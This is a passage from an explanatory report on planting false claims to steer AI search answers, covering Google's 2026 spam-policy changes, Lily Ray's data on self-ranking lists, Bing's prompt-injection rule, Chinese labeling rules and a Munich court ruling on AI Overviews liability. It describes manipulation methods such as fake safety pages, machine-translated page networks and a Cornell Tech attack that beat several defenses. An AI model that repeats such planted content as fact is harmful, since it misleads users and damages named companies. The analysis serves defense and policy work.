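Platforms can also penalise people who plant claims. Until May 2026, Google defined search spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into ranking content highly. It then added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", according to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the change to 15 May and says it extends existing rules rather than creating new ones. Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026) also calls it a clarification. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

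The rules fit a large operation like the Pravda network much better than the kettle firm. Google's examples of abuse include copying feeds, translating them by machine to generate many pages, and running several sites to hide the scale. Google also warns website owners against making a separate page for every variation of a search, including the fan-out queries its AI generates, if the main purpose is to manipulate the answers. The kettle firm has one original, fluent page with no hidden text. Google's general definition still covers the page because it deceives users, but Google would first have to find out that there was no recall.

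Google's rule against exploiting another site's reputation has similar gaps. It doesn't cover press-release services, forums or comment sections, where clinics buy publicity and where the Cornell Tech researchers placed their simulated praise. Other spam rules still apply there.

Google took more action against spam in 2026. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) counts four spam updates during the year. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes one in August that reportedly targeted mass-produced AI text, and Google completed another in October, according to *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026). Some search consultants also noticed more manual penalties that autumn, according to *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026). None of this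 shows how many of the penalised sites had tried to influence AI answers.

The most direct evidence on AI answers concerns lists in which companies rank themselves first. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the search consultant Lily Ray examined AI Overviews for 100 business software searches on three dates between April and June 2026. In 69% of cases where an Overview cited such a list, it didn't recommend the company that wrote the list, and it often recommended competitors from the same list. By October, Ray put the figure at 83%, according to Rijo.

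Ray suspects that Google has changed how it uses these lists. That may be right, but the 69% figure can't confirm it without a comparison from before the supposed change. Ray's data start in April, and Google may never have recommended most of these little-known companies. The drop in search traffic that Ray found at more than 40 sites began in January, four months before the policy changed. Ray also has a commercial interest in the subject, as a consultant to companies that Google has penalised. PPC Land mentions data from another firm, Peec, that show no drop in how often assistants cite self-promoting lists. Both findings could be true, since an assistant can cite a list without recommending the company that wrote it.

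Even if Google discounts what companies write about themselves, that wouldn't protect Velkar. In Ray's examples, praise for competitors in the lists still seemed to count. A filter for self-praise wouldn't catch a firm that attacks a competitor under another name.

As of June 2026, Google hadn't said how it would enforce the new wording, according to Search Engine Journal. The Cornell Tech researchers tried leaving out user-written pages, screening them with a language model, and checking the finished report for unsupported claims. None of these defenses stopped their attack without making the reports worse.

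### Other companies, and China

Other companies' rules tend to cover planted instructions more clearly than planted falsehoods. Microsoft's Bing guidelines for websites prohibit text intended for prompt injection, and sites that include it risk removal. That rule wouldn't cover the kettle firm's page, which contains no instructions. OpenAI tells publishers that ChatGPT's search ranks pages by factors meant to find reliable and relevant information, and that nobody can guarantee a top position. That statement is a reason to distrust vendors who promise one, but it doesn't define manipulation.

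China already had some rules relevant to the trade exposed in March 2026. Its advertising law prohibits false claims about products. Since September 2025, regulations from the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies have required AI-generated content to carry visible labels and hidden file data identifying the service that made it. If the promoters of the invented smart bracelet had labeled their articles as required, readers would have known that AI wrote them, but not that the bracelet didn't exist. The same articles by a human copywriter would have needed no label. Labels can still be useful to an assistant, since dozens of articles from one AI service about an unknown product are unlikely to be independent reviews.

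### Who is liable for a repeated falsehood

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews. Two publishing companies had sued because Overviews associated them with subscription scams. Google's system had confused them with other companies (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Security Management reports that Google announced an appeal and said the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate.

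German courts usually treat a search engine as an indirect participant, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the Overviews as Google's own statements (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). PPC Land lists the court's three reasons. The Overviews presented the material in their own words and structure. They contained claims that appeared in none of the cited sources, which the court considered most important. And the publishers had nobody else to sue, because no website had made those claims.

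Velkar would have a weaker case over a planted recall. The first reason would still apply, but the second wouldn't, because the claim does appear in the cited source. The third would depend on whether Velkar could find the people behind the fake safety site. The court also noted that Google could have compared its answer with the cited pages, but here the answer would have matched them.

Other parts of the judgment would help Velkar. The court required Google to prove damaging factual claims, and Google couldn't prove the recall because it never happened. The court also rejected the argument that users can check the links themselves, since an Overview reads as a complete answer and gives no sign that it might be unreliable. Velkar would be wise to notify Google first, because the court didn't decide whether a company could win without doing so.

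A court in the US state of Georgia gave more weight to warnings. In May 2025 it dismissed a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had told the user that it could make mistakes. That case, too, was about a claim the model had invented, not a planted one. German law isn't settled either. A Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false Overview but found that the one in dispute wasn't false, and Vetrugno notes that a similar case from Hamm can go to the Federal Court of Justice.

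These cases mostly protect the companies and people named in a falsehood. No company could sue for defamation over bixonimania, because the hoax damaged nobody's reputation. A patient who followed bad advice about it would need a different legal claim and would have to prove harm.

### Filling data voids

Reliable publishers can make planting harder by covering a topic before anyone exploits it. Product recalls are a good candidate because the regulator already has the facts. Many official databases show a result only after someone fills in a search form, which a crawler may not do. If the regulator published an ordinary page for each kettle, stating that no recall was on record as of a given date, an assistant could fetch that page when someone asked about the K4. The database could generate these pages automatically. They might resemble the mass-produced pages in Google's spam rules, but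 those rules concern pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, not to help users.

Publishing a denial in advance works only for falsehoods that someone can predict. Nobody could have published a page denying bixonimania before Osmanovic Thunström invented it, or denying the death of Jepp Hansen before Russian state media reported it. Fact-checkers can publish a correction to such a claim only after it has started to spread.

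Reliable pages also cost money to produce, and AI answers reduce the income from them. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages cited in the AI Overviews they collected carried display advertising. They also cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. If publishers respond by producing less, there will be more data voids.

Some publishers want the option to keep their work out of AI answers. The BBC/EBU report calls for publishers to have more control over whether and how assistants use their content. During the study by Xu and colleagues, publishers could opt out of AI Overviews only through settings that also affected how they appeared in ordinary search, so many had a reason to stay in. An easier opt-out would be fairer to publishers, but the kettle firm would never use it, and each reliable site that did would leave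 the planted page with less competition.
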